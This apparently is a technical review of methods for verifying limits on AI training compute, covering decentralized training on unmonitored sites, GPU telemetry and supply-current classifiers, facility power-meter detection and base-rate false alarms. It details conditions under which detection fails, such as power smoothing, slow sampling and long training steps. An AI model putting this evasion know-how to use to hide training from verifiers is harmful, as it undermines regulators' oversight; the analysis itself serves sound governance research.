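Rahman uses a simulation to test whether developers could train large models on small, scattered sites that regulators don't monitor. The simulation multiplies the total number of operations by an efficiency factor, which combines separate losses from infrequent synchronization, from compressing the data and from copies of the model drifting apart as they train. The drift usually causes the largest loss, leaving 15 to 90 percent of the compute effective in the runs he models. Rahman concludes that ordinary internet connections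 would make training about three times as expensive as in a single cluster but would not prevent runs above the thresholds in current laws.

Rahman fitted his simulation's main efficiency factors to runs with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Rahman considers the overall finding robust but the exact values highly uncertain at the largest scales.

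Rahman also expects caps on internet bandwidth to fail, and favors registering chips and protecting whistleblowers. His view is compatible with the two-node study because he considers undeclared sites on the public internet, while an interconnect limit applies inside a declared facility and can be much stricter. But his results make it risky to assume that large-scale training will always need as much traffic as was measured in the testbed.

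### Experiments, evaluations and generated data

AI developers use most of their computing for work other than serving users or the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent of spending at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in roughly the following year. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. These estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares of actual computation may differ.

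Morrison and colleagues counted GPU-hours instead and got a similar result. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours spent on Olmo 3, or 82 percent. Development included failed runs, searches for good training settings and comparisons between data mixtures. Generating training text for the models took another 4.9 million hours on different chips.

A developer's research is hard to divide into training and inference. Many experiments are training runs, but one that fits on a single node sends no gradients to other nodes. Generating training data looks like inference on the network, even though its purpose is to train a model. Evaluations also run a finished or partly trained model, often on thousands of test questions at once and without any users. A rule against training would have to specify which of these activities it covers before a verifier could tell whether a flag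 is correct or a false alarm. The problem is smaller in a data center that only serves users than in one where a developer does its research.

The testbed gap therefore represents full-weight training in which copies or slices of one model on different nodes exchange data at every step. This includes pretraining a large model, later training stages that use the same method, and the training half of reinforcement learning when it spans several nodes. Limits on training compute mainly target large pretraining runs, so this case is important to cover. But it can be a small part of what the chips do. The final pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.05 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 13 percent.

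## Classifiers built on chip telemetry and supply current

Training that sends little data between nodes still changes the chips' power draw and memory use. A verifier who measures these effects at each chip doesn't need to decide where to draw a boundary around the traffic. Two studies from 2026 use such measurements to classify what a GPU is doing. Rahman and Tajdari use the chip's own telemetry. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp measure the current in a GPU's supply cable. The classifiers get 98 and 97 percent of cases right, respectively. Rahman and Tajdari test transfer to a new type of chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp test transfer to new language models. Neither study tests transfer to a data center with live users.

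### Nine counters and 166 features

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters every second from NVML, Nvidia's management library. The counters cover power, temperature, memory and processor use, clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them adds almost no overhead, whereas a more detailed method that the paper cites makes the monitored work take 13 to 54 times as long.

The 117 hours of recordings come from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were idle periods or other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

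For the main result, Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. They describe each window with 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics of one counter, such as its average, highest value or spread. Fifteen are autocorrelations, which detect repeating patterns by measuring how closely a counter follows its own value 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. Others describe how fast memory use grows or how much of the window the GPU spends idle. A random forest then labels the window as training or not by combining the votes of 400 decision trees.

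These classifiers need features that describe change over time because a chip's average workload doesn't separate the classes. A separate test on an H100 covered 286 configurations without training, most of them inference. In 101 of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range of training. Large batches pushed image classification into this range, and prefill matched training almost exactly.

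To measure accuracy, they divide the runs into five groups and test the classifier on each group after fitting it on the other four. All windows from one run stay in the same group, because neighboring windows share half their readings and a random split would test the classifier on data it had partly seen. With this grouping, the classifier labels 98.2 percent of windows correctly. The paper introduces this as a result for ordinary work, but the figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include most of the 421 runs of deliberately disguised training, which is harder to detect in both studies. On new runs of ordinary work, the classifier made no errors when it had data from all nine chips.

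### New chips and new workloads

Different runs of the same workload can still end up in both the training and test sets. The paper reports 162 workloads in its text, but the categories in its table add up to 149. On either count, each workload ran about nine times, so for most test runs, the training set includes other runs of the same workload.

This also affects the tests on new chips. Classifiers fitted on one data center GPU, unlike those fitted on a consumer GPU, were more than 90 percent accurate on another data center GPU. Classifiers fitted on eight chip types and tested on the ninth made no errors for eight of the nine types. The exception was the B200, where accuracy was 99.4 percent according to the text and 99.8 percent according to the table.

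The classifier had almost certainly been trained on the ninth chip's workloads, using data from the other eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari held out only the ninth chip's data, and they mention that some workloads didn't run on every chip, for instance because of too little memory, which implies that many ran on several. They don't report the overlap, but nine runs per workload on nine chip types would be consistent with a typical workload running about once on each. The test therefore shows that the classifier can recognize a familiar workload on an unfamiliar chip.

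For unfamiliar workloads, the more relevant accuracy figure is 97.6 percent, the average when Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary workload at a time. The error rate was therefore 2.4 percent, compared with at most 0.6 percent for a new chip. Tests within one chip type also suggest that unfamiliar workloads are harder to classify than new chips. On the laptop GPU, a classifier fitted only on that chip's other runs reached 95.1 percent accuracy, while one fitted on the eight other chip types reached 100 percent. The first classifier may have done worse because each chip had so few runs per workload that leaving out a run often meant leaving out the workload too. But it also had much less data, which could explain part of the difference.

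With an average of 97.6 percent, the classifier could still misjudge some workloads every time. The paper's text lists 93 ordinary workloads. If each counts equally, a classifier that always misjudged two of them and got the rest right would average almost 98 percent. A data center may run a single workload on thousands of chips, so a verifier would need to know which workloads fail, but the paper reports only the average.

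Production work also lasts much longer than the 1,404 runs, which took about 65 hours of clock time in total, or less than three minutes each on average. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, found that fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters began with about three minutes of loading and setup. Some of the telemetry windows, particularly for large models, may therefore show startup. A few of the 166 features describe this phase, such as the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds. A production server can run for weeks after starting, so a verifier would rarely see it load.

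### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that responds to changes in a magnetic field, around the supply cable of one H200. The verifier would own this probe, so the result wouldn't depend on the operator's software. The probe takes about ten million readings per second for five seconds. It doesn't respond to steady current, so, unlike NVML, it can't measure average power.

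They made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Of these, 680 cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded ten times running inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. The other 250 cover an idle GPU and 24 kinds of non-AI computation, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. From each recording they computed 30 features that don't depend on the signal's absolute strength. Most are the shares of the signal in different frequency bands.

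Here the cross-validation keeps all recordings of a model in the same group, so the classifier is always tested on models it wasn't trained on. This is stricter than splitting by run. The classifier correctly labels 97 percent of recordings as training, inference or other computation, while always answering "training" would be right 55 percent of the time. All recordings came from one H200 and used 512-token inputs, so the study can't show whether the result holds on a second H200, let alone on another type of GPU.

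In the inference recordings, each model repeatedly reads a batch of inputs, of the same size as in training, but never generates an answer, so the recordings contain no decode. This is a good way to isolate what training adds, because the two recordings of a model differ only in the task, but it represents only part of what a production service does. Where an operator runs prefill and decode on separate nodes, the recordings resemble only the work of the prefill nodes, though with much shorter prompts than Kimi's users send. Decode nodes made up more than half of the nodes in DeepSeek's service.

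Leaving out decode could hide false alarms. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, training stands out mainly because of the optimizer update, when the GPU changes the weights. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, making it quieter than the forward and backward passes. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe decode as also memory-bound, and lower in power than prefill, in *LLM-PowerTrace*, a collection of power recordings from 1,788 fine-tuning and 405 serving runs. A GPU that handles both prefill and decode therefore also alternates between busy and quiet periods. The training and serving patterns may well differ in length or frequency, but only recordings with decode could show whether the classifier tells them apart.

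The risk is probably smaller on dedicated decode GPUs. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), which studies a single server that separates prefill from decode, describes decode power as flat. A flat signal has no quiet gap that a classifier could mistake for an optimizer update.

### Training steps longer than the recording

Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every five-second training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. Some of their runs used gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several small batches before it updates the weights. They normally used four batches per update, but used fewer for three models so that a full cycle fit into the recording. The cycles of those models then took 1.06 to 1.24 seconds.

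Production steps can be much longer. Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, the later version of the Microsoft study that Rahman and Tajdari cite, report that power in production training clusters swings "every few seconds". The traffic estimates for large models assumed steps of 6.2 and ten seconds. If a recording of length W starts at a random moment, and a step of length T (longer than W) contains one update of length u, then

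share of recordings with a complete update = (W − u) / T

At most 81 percent of five-second recordings contain the whole update when steps take 6.2 seconds, and at most 50 percent when steps take ten seconds. The other recordings contain only the forward and backward passes, perhaps with a fragment of the update. The classifier might still recognize training from the backward pass, which inference doesn't have. But the study contains no such recordings, so its 97 percent result doesn't apply to them.

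The update also becomes shorter in large runs. In fully sharded training, each GPU updates only its own slice of the weights, so with 64 GPUs, each does 1/64 of the work. Larger batches also lengthen the rest of the step. The part of training that is easiest to recognize on the testbed can therefore become a very small part of the signal, even when the operator has only chosen an efficient setup.

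Longer recordings would help and need not produce more data. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy was still 94.6 percent. A full minute at that rate contains fewer than a twentieth of the readings in one of their original five-second recordings. However, most features describe the whole recording, so one brief update in a minute of data would hardly change them. The study also includes a rule that searches for a single short, mostly low-frequency dip in the current. This rule is better suited to long steps, but its threshold also comes from recordings without decode.

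Longer steps could be an advantage for telemetry. One reading per second is too slow to follow steps of about a second, but a ten-second step repeats three times in a 30-second window. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't seem to depend much on this repetition, because it was still 98.15 percent accurate with windows of only five seconds. Five readings are too few to show much repetition, so the classifier probably relies mostly on the levels of the counters and their short-term variation. Those depend on the model, the batch size and the number of requests.

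### What the studies varied

The table compares the two testbeds with conditions in a production data center.

| Condition | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | nine Nvidia models | one H200 |
| Models | up to 70 billion parameters in training, 671 billion in inference | 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters |
| Kind of inference | text, images, speech and others | reading inputs only |
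| Live requests that rise and fall | no | no |
| Many users on one server | no | no |
| Training across several servers | no, at most eight GPUs in one server | no, a single GPU |
| Change of serving software | no separate test | no |

Rahman and Tajdari list multi-node clusters and inference for many users among the gaps in their study. They also tested no chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

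They expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the GPUs have to communicate so much. They think the classifier already recognizes NVLink exchanges in fully sharded training. None of the nine counters measures NVLink, so the classifier can detect these exchanges only indirectly, for example through pauses in power draw. When GPUs communicate between servers, the length of these pauses depends on the network.

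Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100s each and recorded power ten times a second. The fluctuations were present at every scale and became more pronounced as they added servers, which they attribute to more communication and synchronization. This supports the expectation that larger runs are easier to recognize. It also means the feature values change with cluster size, and a classifier fitted on at most eight GPUs has no examples of the larger values. GPUs also wait for one another when they serve one model from many servers, and neither classifier has been given any recordings of that.

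### Changing demand

A server's power draw during inference depends on how many requests arrive. In another test by Vercellino and colleagues, a server with four H100s ran Llama 3 70B. Its power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 requests per second, and further requests mainly made users wait longer. Sixteen such servers training an image model drew 12 to 48 kilowatts in total, or 0.75 to 3 kilowatts each. The power draw of a busy inference server is therefore within the range seen in training, and that of a quiet one may be too.

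This weakens Rahman and Tajdari's argument that training stands out because it uses about three times as much energy per token. The nine counters don't include the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues found, for both fine-tuning and serving, that when a GPU has reached its power limit, more computation takes more time but doesn't raise the power. The extra energy for training then appears as a longer run, and a 30-second window can't show how long the same work would have taken as inference.

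The way a testbed generates requests can also create a pattern that live demand lacks. Many benchmarks keep a fixed number of requests in progress. Wang and colleagues observed that these requests start together and finish at about the same time, and then the next group starts, so power rises and falls in a regular cycle. They call this the inference counterpart of training iterations. Real users send prompts of different lengths at irregular times, which should blur the cycle. A testbed with this kind of load may therefore make inference look more like training than it does in production, and the classifier could do better in production. Wang and colleagues also replayed a recorded stream of real requests, so their data would allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of load.

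Both studies mostly recorded GPUs that had work to do, and Gargiulo and Kulp repeated every task without a break. In a working cluster, GPUs often sit idle with a program loaded. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded telemetry every second from 756 GPUs at a university over 31 days. While a program was loaded, there was almost no activity 19.7 percent of the time, counting only periods of at least five seconds. An L40S, for example, drew about 110 watts in this state and about 35 when nothing was loaded.

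Waiting affected serving most, accounting for 48 percent of the energy used by long-running services on the cluster. When Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft on their own machines, the share ranged from 7 to 65 percent. Training jobs also waited, for 13 percent of their running time. During a long wait, almost the only signal a classifier can use is the amount of memory in use, which can be the same for a paused training run and a server without requests. Mistaking one for the other matters less if the verifier counts computation than if it counts hours, because a waiting GPU isn't training anything. Partly busy windows are harder to judge, and a service with irregular demand produces many of them.

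### Telemetry from working clusters

The Microsoft study by Patel and colleagues remains the clearest production evidence that training and inference draw power differently. Training clusters reached 97 percent of the power available to them, and inference clusters reached 79 percent. Power changed by up to 37.5 percent of capacity within two seconds in training, and by up to 9 percent in inference. Inference also followed a daily cycle as users came and went.

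These figures describe whole rows of server racks. On a single server, the peaks are similar, because reading a prompt often drives a GPU to its rated power or beyond. Power across the row stays steadier because prompts reach different servers at different times, so the spikes rarely coincide. The contrast in production is therefore better evidence for measuring many machines at once than for classifying single chips. The study also dates from the time of A100 servers and smaller models.

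Operators may not have the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier needs. According to Patel and colleagues, a cloud company that gives a customer's virtual machine direct control of a GPU usually loses access to the fast monitoring tools. The alternative available in 2024 gave a reading every five seconds at best, so a 30-second window would contain at most six readings instead of 30. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) collected telemetry from 14 production H100s every 30 seconds, which would leave one reading per window. These GPUs averaged only 0.11 percent utilization over 18 days.

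Faster monitoring is practical where the operator wants it. Lei and colleagues' program used less than 0.05 percent of the processor's time and stored 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day. Rahman and Tajdari recommend that others test different sampling rates. Until someone does, a verifier would have to require one reading per second to rely on their results.

Some counters can also be misleading. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of GPU monitoring, warns that the usual utilization figure can overstate real use by orders of magnitude, because it counts all the time that any program is running on the GPU, even if most of the chip is idle. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a training run stopped completely because its GPUs were stuck waiting for one another. Power fell, but utilization stayed at 100 percent. Large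 runs fail often, so a production classifier would encounter this combination of full utilization and reduced power, but a testbed with runs of a few minutes is unlikely to include it.

The recordings by Lei and colleagues would allow a much larger test. They cover up to 562,000 GPU-hours (756 GPUs for 31 days), nearly 5,000 times as much as Rahman and Tajdari's, and include power, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. The jobs came from real users, so many of the workloads would be new to the classifier. The cluster is academic, and its owners don't claim that it represents industry. The labels are a more serious problem, because Lei and colleagues labeled jobs as training or serving by searching for keywords in the job data. If the classifier's output differed from a label, it would be hard to tell which was wrong. An operator knows what its own jobs do and could supply better labels, but the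 verifier would have to check them.

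## From one chip to the power meter of a facility

A meter on a building's electricity supply would be less intrusive for an operator than a sensor on every chip, and the verifier could own it and seal it against tampering. In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues simulated using such a meter to detect training. With a suitable meter, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Whether this result holds in a real data center depends on how well the simulation represents training, serving and the equipment between the chips and the meter.

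### Why the power rises and falls

During training, a GPU draws more power while it computes and less while it waits for gradients from the other GPUs. All GPUs in a run wait for the same gradient exchange, so their power rises and falls together.

*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* describes a power spike during the exchange, but measurements in two other papers support a drop. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, shows power readings from a large training job on H100 racks. The chips run near their rated power while they compute and can fall close to idle power while they communicate. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar square wave, with regular drops on all eight servers training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

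The length of the cycle depends mainly on how many tokens each GPU processes between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. A GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about one second for 1,000 tokens and more than ten seconds for 10,000. Any part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with the computation makes the cycle longer.

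One second is therefore typical, but an operator can easily change it. According to Choukse and colleagues, the drops come about a second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. Kimpson and colleagues search for cycles that repeat at 0.3 to 1.7 hertz (Hz, or times per second), which covers steps of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The steps of 6.2 and ten seconds assumed earlier for large models are too slow for this range. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies, but would then have to analyze longer stretches of data at a time.

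### The simulated facility

The training part of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of how AI data centers could disturb the grid. Power in each simulated run cycles at its own frequency between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The high-power phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of every cycle, and then power falls by about 30 percent. Ko and Zhu had no access to recordings from large facilities, which are proprietary. But their curves resemble published ones, and reviewers from Amazon Web Services and Meta found them consistent with their own experience. The drops to near idle in Microsoft's data suggest that 30 percent may understate the drop.

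Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the frequency. One overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run. Studies they cite found that such faults cut training speed by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours.

In Ko and Zhu's simulated facility, one large training run uses 90 percent of the AI computing power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The permitted case is the same, except that inference replaces the large run. The 90 percent is their educated guess about sites built to train the largest models. A cloud data center with many medium-sized customers would have several cycles of similar strength, or none that dominates.

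Cooling and other steady equipment add to the facility's total power draw but don't hide the cycle. Ko and Zhu treat 80 percent of a one-gigawatt site's load as constant, so a 30 percent drop in the other 20 percent lowers the total by 60 megawatts, or 6 percent. Power supplies also let most of the cycle through. According to Choukse and colleagues, power supplies normally absorb GPU peaks of around 50 milliseconds, but a one-second cycle is twenty times as long, and the swings from large jobs reach the building's supply and the grid.

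### Following a drifting frequency

A detector that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency fails when the frequency moves, because the peak smears out. Kimpson and colleagues therefore use a tracker of a kind developed for sonar and for gravitational-wave searches. It cuts a 300-second recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power fluctuates in each of 23 narrow frequency bins. It then finds the path through the frames, one bin per frame, with the highest score:

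V = [sum of ln(strength in the chosen bin / median strength in that frame) − number of bins moved] / 36

The first term raises a path's score for staying on a strong cycle, and the second lowers it for jumping around. A real training cycle drifts slowly, so a path can follow it with little penalty. Noise also contains strong bins, but they appear in different places from frame to frame. In one example, pure inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. A path that doesn't move needs an average strength of about 2.5 times the median to reach the threshold.

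The tracker detected all 200 simulated training recordings when the frequency typically drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent when it drifted by 1.5 Hz. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent without drift, but only 59 percent at 0.1 Hz of drift and 23 percent at 0.4 Hz. These rates are for single five-minute recordings, and a verifier could combine several recordings into one decision about a longer period.

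### What the meter has to record

The tracker works only if the cycle is still detectable in the meter's readings. Each row of the table changes one condition and leaves the meter otherwise ideal.

| Condition | Training recordings detected |
|---|---|
| 2 to 20 readings per second | nearly all |
| 1 reading per second | 33 percent |
| Each reading averaged over 0.5 seconds | 94 percent |
| Each reading averaged over 1 second | 32 percent |
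| Equipment before the meter removes 90 to 100 percent of the signal near 1.0 to 1.2 Hz | 45 to 63 percent |

One-second averaging erases the cycle of a run with one-second steps, because each reading covers exactly one cycle and so all readings are equal. With other step lengths, part of the power swing remains, about 64 percent at 0.5 Hz and 21 percent at 1.5 Hz, which is why the tracker still detects a third of the runs. Half-second averaging preserves 64 percent of the swing even at 1 Hz.

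Two readings per second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes. At that rate, cycles faster than 1 Hz appear at a false, lower frequency, where the tracker can still detect them. Many meters filter out fast changes to prevent this effect. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole search range.

The power readings an operator already collects may not meet these modest requirements. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs a value only every few seconds. The readings are also consistently too high. A verifier would have to install its own meters, for example at the site's 60 main switchboards, which each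 supply about 1,400 GPUs on average.

### From one card to 10,000

Kimpson and colleagues also recorded training on a single real A100. The card drew about 370 watts, and the training cycle changed this by only a few watts, or about 0.4 percent. A single card has no other GPUs to wait for, so its power never drops as deeply as in the cluster model. The drop there is 30 percent, 75 times as large, so a verifier who judged facility metering by this card would wrongly dismiss facility metering. The single-GPU current classifier did not need the drop because it relied mainly on the optimizer update.

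A single card can also mislead in the other direction. The A100's power controller made the card's power draw rise and fall 0.31 to 0.45 times per second whenever the load varied, which is within the range of frequencies the tracker searches. On one card, this fluctuation could easily look like training. It should matter much less in a cluster, because the controllers on different cards work independently.

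If the power draw of N cards swings in step, the total swing is N times that of one card. If the cards swing independently, their highs and lows partly cancel, and the total swing typically grows only with the square root of N. For 10,000 cards, that is about 100 times the swing of one card, instead of 10,000 times. The table assumes 30 watts for the controller, a value that Kimpson and colleagues use in one of their simulations.

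| Source of the swing | One card | 10,000 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training cycle as measured on the A100, in step | 1.5 W | 15 kW |
| Training cycle in the cluster model (30 percent of 850 W), in step | 255 W | 2,550 kW |
| Power controllers, independent | 30 W | 3 kW |

The controller's swing on one card is 20 times as large as the measured training cycle. Across 10,000 cards, however, even that shallow cycle would be five times as large as the controllers' combined swing, and the training cycle in the cluster model would be 850 times as large.

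There is good evidence that power swings during training add up in step. Choukse and colleagues report that the swings grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. At Meta, power peaks on different racks are milliseconds apart, which hardly blurs a one-second cycle. Vercellino and colleagues found that the standard deviation of training power rose linearly from 2 to 16 servers, a factor of 8. If the servers' power had varied independently, it would have risen by a factor of only 2.8. But this measurement covers whole sessions, including slow changes such as startup, so it doesn't isolate the one-second cycle.

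It is less certain that the controllers act independently. If only 100 of the 10,000 controllers moved together, their cards would add another 3 kilowatts, as much as all the others combined. A shared control system could cause this. Meta's software lowers the power limits of all GPUs behind a piece of distribution equipment when that equipment nears capacity. The software averages power over seven seconds before it acts, which is probably too slow to produce power swings like those of a training cycle, but a faster system might. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) asks whether a shared power cap could synchronize separate training jobs.

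Some kinds of training would gain less from scale. In DiLoCo, the copies of the model take many steps before they wait for one another. If 16 equal copies ran independently, their combined swing would be only about a quarter of that of a fully synchronized run. Reinforcement learning can spend most of its time generating answers, which doesn't involve this cycle. Choukse and colleagues want developers to explore less synchronous training because it would strain the grid less, so operators may have reasons to adopt it that are unrelated to verification.

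### The untested model of inference

The false-alarm rate depends on simulated inference, which is the weakest part of the study. Ko and Zhu left inference out, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from published descriptions of serving software. They did not check it against measured power. The model combines a steady load, random fluctuations from decode and short pulses from prefill. They deliberately made the fluctuations large.

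The model's power fluctuations are probably much too large for a whole facility. In the model, serving power typically changes by about half of peak power over a few seconds. Patel and colleagues found that power in Microsoft's production inference clusters changed by at most 9 percent of capacity within two seconds.

Scale explains much of the difference. The simulation treats all serving as one instance. In a real facility, 10,000 GPUs might form 1,250 separate servers, each with its own requests. If the servers' power fluctuated independently, the combined fluctuation would shrink by a factor of about 35, the square root of 1,250, from 40 percent of peak power to about 1.1 percent.

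Quieter inference should make training easier to detect, but it could also cause more false alarms. The tracker compares each frequency with the typical strength around it, so a weak cycle can score high if everything else is quiet. Each of the small fine-tuning runs in the simulation uses 1.25 percent of peak power and drops by 80 percent in every cycle, a swing of 1 percent of peak power. Noise from the simulated inference hides this swing. In the facility with 1,250 servers, the swing would be as large as the inference noise but concentrated near one frequency, while the noise is spread over many, so the swing could set off the tracker.

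Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the tracker would also find permitted fine-tuning. Leaving out the small jobs when they set the threshold changed detection by at most 2 percentage points, but they measured this with the loud version of inference. A threshold from their simulation would therefore be unsafe even if real serving were calmer than they assumed.

### Honest services with a regular cycle

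The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested this with simulated loads that involve no training, including a repetitive non-AI calculation, a power controller and inference with requests arriving at regular intervals. They used three classifiers, which either added other features of the power curve to the tracker's score or used those features instead. All three perfectly separated training from the study's ordinary inference, but they also flagged every recording of these regular loads as training.

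They name two honest services that could have such a cycle. One is batch inference, such as when a developer runs a model on a large set of test questions, and the other is a pool of servers that only does prefill, under steady demand. *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives prefill times of 0.72 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 1.84 seconds for 32,000. Servers that process such prompts one after another would repeat their work at about 1.4 Hz for the shorter prompts and 0.5 Hz for the longer ones, both within the search range.

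Real prompts vary in length, which should make each server's power cycle less regular. The servers are also unlikely to stay synchronized. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller swings from inference because fewer servers work in synchrony. If 10,000 GPUs worked in 312 independent groups of 32 and each group's power fell by 30 percent in every cycle, the total would typically swing by about 1.7 percent. In the simulated test, the whole serving load rose and fell together by 50 percent. Such a severe case might require a central scheduler to send out requests in rounds.

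The size of the swing might therefore help a verifier distinguish a large training run from periodic serving. The tracker doesn't use it, because its score measures only how far the cycle stands out from other fluctuations. Comparing sites might also help. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, facilities that share one training job follow the same step clock. Two unrelated services would be unlikely to drift in frequency together for hours. No published work has tested either idea on real recordings.

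### Smoothing for the sake of the grid

Ordinary grid management may remove the signal. Large power swings from training can damage generators and make the grid unstable, so utilities limit them. Choukse and colleagues give 0.1 to 20 Hz as an example of a frequency range that a utility may restrict, and this includes the tracker's entire search range. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also mentions grid-connection requirements that limit how far demand may oscillate. Ko and Zhu, however, state that their model describes facilities that do not smooth their power.

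Operators can fill the drops in power by making the chips do extra work. Ardestani and colleagues explored a program that constantly runs meaningless calculations on spare GPU capacity. One software setting turns it on, and it can add nearly 800 watts per GPU while slowing training by less than 3 percent. They report that it completely removed the power pulses caused by training on a cluster the size of a whole site. Choukse and colleagues describe similar software at Microsoft that reduces performance by less than 5 percent.

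NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a related function that can limit how quickly power changes and keep it above a set floor. The floor can be as high as 90 percent of the chip's rated power. When Microsoft simulated a 90 percent floor on its recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5 percent. Power still varies, because short peaks can reach 110 percent of rated power. Choukse and colleagues calculate that this variation could be too much for a utility that allows a swing of only 10 megawatts on a 100-megawatt job.

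The tracker may be able to detect a power swing that is small enough for the grid. One percent of a 100-megawatt job is a megawatt, which could stand out if the rest of the load were steady. Meta's graph of smoothed power doesn't show whether the tracker could detect such a swing, because it was meant to show whether visible pulses had gone. Running the tracker on a recording of smoothed power, taken with a fast enough meter, would help test this.

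Energy storage smooths power by charging during the drops and discharging during the peaks, without wasting computation. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) built a 10-kilowatt single-rack prototype that needs no changes to the training software. If the storage serves a whole building or row, a verifier can place its meter between the storage and the chips. The verifier can also measure the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage. With storage in the racks, a verifier at Meta's site would need meters in about 2,300 GPU racks instead of at 60 switchboards.

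Moving the meter doesn't help when the chips fill the drops in power, because the power they draw through the supply cable is already smooth. The verifier could ask the operator to switch the smoothing off for an inspection, but during a large training run this might break the utility's limits. The verifier could also ask why smoothing is on, since servers that answer independent requests have little need for it. The answer would be weak evidence, because an operator may use the same settings on every machine.

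## What small error rates mean across a whole data center

A detector that is rarely wrong can still raise millions of false alarms a day in a data center, because it makes so many decisions there. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the 30-second windows that contained no training. A day has 2,880 such windows if they don't overlap, so 100,000 GPUs produce 288 million. If none of the GPUs is training a model and the classifier errs as often as it did on the testbed, it raises about 8.8 million false alarms a day.

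### How many flags are correct

Suppose that 1 percent of the windows do contain training, for example because 1,000 of the GPUs train all day. The classifier caught 98.9 percent of training windows, so the day's flags are

correct flags: 2.88 million × 0.989 ≈ 2.85 million

false flags: 285 million × 0.0306 ≈ 8.7 million

Only about one flag in four is correct. In general, if a share p of the windows contains training, the detector catches a share r of those windows, and f is the false-alarm rate, then

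share of flags that are correct = r p / (r p + f (1 − p))

Statisticians call p the base rate. It is easy to overlook, because test data usually contain a lot of whatever the detector is meant to find. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4 percent of flags were correct. Their published rates imply that about 54 percent of the test windows contained training. The same classifier does much worse where training is rare:

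| Windows that contain training | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 54 percent (the test data) | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 78 percent |
| 1 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent |

One percent of a large site's GPUs can still do a substantial amount of training. At the speed assumed earlier for the GPUs in a GB200 rack, 1,000 GPUs could do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

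A verifier who adds up chip-hours can subtract the expected false alarms only if they know the site's own false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose 1,000 GPUs are training and 99,000 are doing permitted work. The classifier should wrongly flag the equivalent of about 3,030 GPUs, so subtracting those from a total of 4,020 would reveal the training. But a site with no training and a false-alarm rate of 4.0 percent would produce the same total.

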